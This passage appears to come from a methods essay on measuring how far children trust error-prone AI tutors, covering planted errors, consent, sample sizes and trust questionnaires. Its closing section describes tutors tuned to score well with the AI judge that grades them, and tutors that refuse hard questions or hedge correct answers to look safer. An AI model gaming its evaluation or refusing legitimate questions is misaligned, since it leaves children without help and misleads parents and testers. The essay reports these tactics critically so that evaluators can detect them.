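*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* describes a recent precedent for planting errors, in the chatbot-building workshops for learners aged 8 to 18. The interface gave no sign that the software was inserting errors, and learners couldn't turn this off. Parents gave written consent to the study, the learners agreed to take part, and a university ethics board approved it. All students did the same activities, whether or not they had consent for the research. Giving everyone the same activities is easier to defend in a lesson about AI mistakes, where finding errors is part of the point, than in a product test, where a child whose parents refuse should get a tutor with no planted errors or another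 activity.

Researchers should tell parents in advance that the tutor will make deliberate mistakes and show them examples. Deciding what to tell the children is harder, because a warning that four statements are false would turn the session into a hunt for errors. The researchers can truthfully tell the child that they want to find out how good the tutor is, and that she may stop whenever she likes. If the product normally comes with a warning that it makes mistakes, the test version should have the same warning.

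Researchers also need to consider when to debrief the children. *Closeness, trust, and perceived social support in child-robot relationship formation* (van Straten, Kühne and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which the researchers waited until every child had finished, then explained to the whole class how the robot worked. This prevented early participants from influencing later ones. With planted errors, the same schedule could leave a child believing something false for days. If the researchers correct her at once, though, she may tell her friends about the octopus. They can avoid both problems by testing a class in one day or by using new statements each day. They can still meet with the whole class at the end to explain that they planned the mistakes and that believing them wasn't silly.

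### A worked example

Suppose the experiment produces these invented results, where A_right and A_wrong are the shares of right and wrong statements that children accept.

| | Plain version | Expressive version |
|---|---|---|
| A_right | 85% | 92% |
| A_wrong | 45% | 62% |
| Acceptance gap | 40 points | 30 points |
| All 16 statements accepted | 75% | 84.5% |

Children accepted more of what the expressive tutor told them, but their trust was less well calibrated, because their acceptance of errors rose by 17 points and their acceptance of true statements rose by only seven.

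Whether these children are worse off depends on how often the real tutor is wrong. If it is right 95% of the time, then over 100 statements the expressive version gives a child 6.65 more true beliefs and 0.85 more false ones than the plain version does. A parent should prefer the plain version if the harm from a false belief is more than about eight times the benefit of a true one, which is plausible for advice about medicines but not for facts about octopuses. If the tutor is right less than about 71% of the time, the expressive version adds more false beliefs than true ones.

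To know how many children to recruit, researchers can use a standard formula for comparing two shares, p₁ and p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of children in each group. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none (the 5% level), and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size (80% power). With shares of 0.45 and 0.62, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4831 ÷ 0.0289, or about 131.1, so the study needs 132 children per group if each child judges one wrong statement.

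Each child in this experiment judges four wrong statements, so researchers need fewer children than if each judged only one. But four judgements by one child are less informative than one judgement by each of four children, because a trusting child tends to accept all four statements. To account for this, researchers multiply n by [1 + (m − 1)ρ] ÷ m, where m is the number of wrong statements per child and ρ (rho) measures how alike one child's judgements are, from 0 to 1. With four statements and a ρ of 0.3, they need 63 children per group. With eight statements they would need 51, only 12 fewer for twice as many planted errors. If ρ were 1, adding statements wouldn't reduce the number of children needed.

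With these numbers, researchers can detect that children accept more errors from the expressive version, but not that the acceptance gap has shrunk. The gap differs by only ten points between the versions, and all four shares used to calculate that difference add uncertainty. If each child judged one right and one wrong statement, and the two judgements were unrelated, researchers would need about 540 children per group. With 12 right and four wrong statements and the same ρ for both kinds, they would need about 240. They would need fewer if children who accept more truths also tend to accept more errors. If a company tests 63 children per group and reports a change in the gap, a good deal of that change is probably noise.

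### Why a questionnaire can't replace the test

Asking children whether they trust a tutor takes a few minutes and requires no deception, so developers will be tempted to do only that. *Do Children Trust AI, and Should They?* (Ragone, Buono and colleagues, CHI 2026) presents a questionnaire for this purpose, the K-AI Trust Scale. The researchers developed it with children aged 9 to 11 at one Italian primary school, and 85 children took part in the final validation.

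The answers were fairly consistent with one another. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that usually runs from 0 to 1, was 0.72 for all nine questions and 0.76 without the two weakest. But a model in which the questions measure a single thing, trust, fitted the data poorly. Its comparative fit index was 0.84, below the 0.90 or 0.95 that researchers usually look for, and its estimated error (RMSEA) was 0.13, above the usual limit of 0.08.

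The wording is a bigger problem for anyone comparing two tutors. The questions are about "smart systems", "intelligent systems" or "a computer" in general, not the tutor the child has just used, and three of them concern personal data. One question is whether intelligent systems can make mistakes. They can, so a child who strongly agrees may be well informed rather than distrustful.

In an earlier stage of the same research, children answered a more direct question about whether what a voice assistant says is always true. Half said "sometimes" and 17% said "yes". "Sometimes" is a sensible answer, but a child who gives it can still believe a specific false claim, such as that an octopus has two hearts.

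The Amsterdam scales are more specific, because children rate statements about a particular robot, such as "I feel that Nao is trustworthy". Van Straten and colleagues tested them with 87 Dutch children aged 7 to 11. The scales for closeness and trust are internally consistent (alphas of 0.84 and 0.86). Children answer using bars of increasing height, because smiley faces might have hinted at the desired answer.

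The trust scale measures whether a child thinks the robot is honest and well-meaning, not whether she thinks it is right. The average score was 4.60 out of 5 after about eight minutes with the robot. If a plain tutor scored that high, an expressive one could score at most 0.4 points higher, even if it made children believe far more errors. Trust also correlated with closeness at 0.73, so a tutor that children felt closer to would probably score higher on trust.

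Van Straten and colleagues preferred questionnaires partly because behaviour is an ambiguous sign of a mental state. A child who leans towards a robot may like it or may be struggling to hear it. This is a fair objection to measuring closeness through behaviour, but it matters less here because researchers want to know whether children act on wrong statements, and the quiz book records that. Ragone and colleagues suggest adding trust games or observation to their scale.

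Questionnaires are still useful alongside the experiment. If children accept more errors from the expressive version, their ratings of how kind and how clever it seemed may help to explain why. In the worked example, a good trust questionnaire would probably score the expressive tutor higher, because children did trust it more. But the score would be the same whether the extra trust went to true statements or false ones.

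### Age bands and new versions

Researchers should report every result separately for each age band. KORA uses ages 7–9, 10–12 and 13–17, on the grounds that the youngest group thinks concretely and trusts authority, while adolescents have more autonomy and face different pressures. Those bands suit a homework chatbot, but tests of talking toys should also cover ages 3–4 and 5–6, because children begin to give accuracy more weight than confidence at about five. If an expressive voice raised acceptance of errors by 15 points among three-year-olds and lowered it by 15 points among twelve-year-olds, the average across both groups could show no change.

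Each age band needs its own full sample. With four planted errors per child and 63 children in each of two groups, testing all five bands takes 630 children. This is a lot for a small toy company, which could test one band and sell the toy only for those ages. The youngest children will need a picture book and a shorter session.

Testers should repeat part one whenever the underlying model, its instructions or its voice changes, because a newer model isn't necessarily safer. Herlin reports that GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 both scored lower on KORA than the earlier GPT-5.2. Telling a model the child's age raised scores by 26 points on average, so deleting the line of instructions that gives the age could matter as much as changing the model.

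Testers should therefore use the product as sold. KORA now does this for apps, with 104 conversations through each app's real interface and 22 checks of the product itself. Part two is too expensive to repeat after every update, so a reasonable rule is to repeat it when the tutor's manner changes or when part one shows a meaningful change in the tutor's errors or hedging.

### How a developer could pass and still fail children

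A company could follow much of this procedure and still mislead parents without inventing any data. The easiest way is to run a small experiment. With 20 children per group and one judgement each, the experiment would have only about a 19% chance of detecting the rise from 45% to 62%. The company could then announce that it found no significant difference.

To show that its expressive tutor is safe, a company should state beforehand how large a rise in A_wrong it would tolerate, then show that the true rise is probably smaller. This takes more children than detecting a large harm. If the true rise is zero, ruling out a rise of five points would take about 580 children per group, with four errors per child and the same ρ of 0.3.

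A company could also tune its tutor to the test. Arif and colleagues trained their child-safe model using feedback from the same AI judge that later scored it, and they warn that part of its improvement may reflect what that judge tends to score highly. They also had people compare its answers with those of a strong rival, and the raters preferred the new model's answers more often. A company that skips human comparison may have trained its tutor only to score well with the judge. Outside testers should keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

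High overall scores can hide a specific weakness. KORA mentions a product that scored 88.3% overall, and reports that developers most often overlook harms to children's thinking and independence, such as when a tutor gives an answer instead of guiding the child. A tutor can also get a low error rate by refusing hard questions, or score well on false confidence by hedging everything. The company should therefore publish how many questions the tutor declined and how often it hedged correct answers.

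The hardest failure to detect is a tutor that passes a fair test and then changes with use. Researchers test it with children who first used it that morning, while a child at home may have used it for a year and told it about her personal life. Repeating part two with children who have used the tutor for several months would show whether they have become better at spotting its errors or have stopped looking for them.
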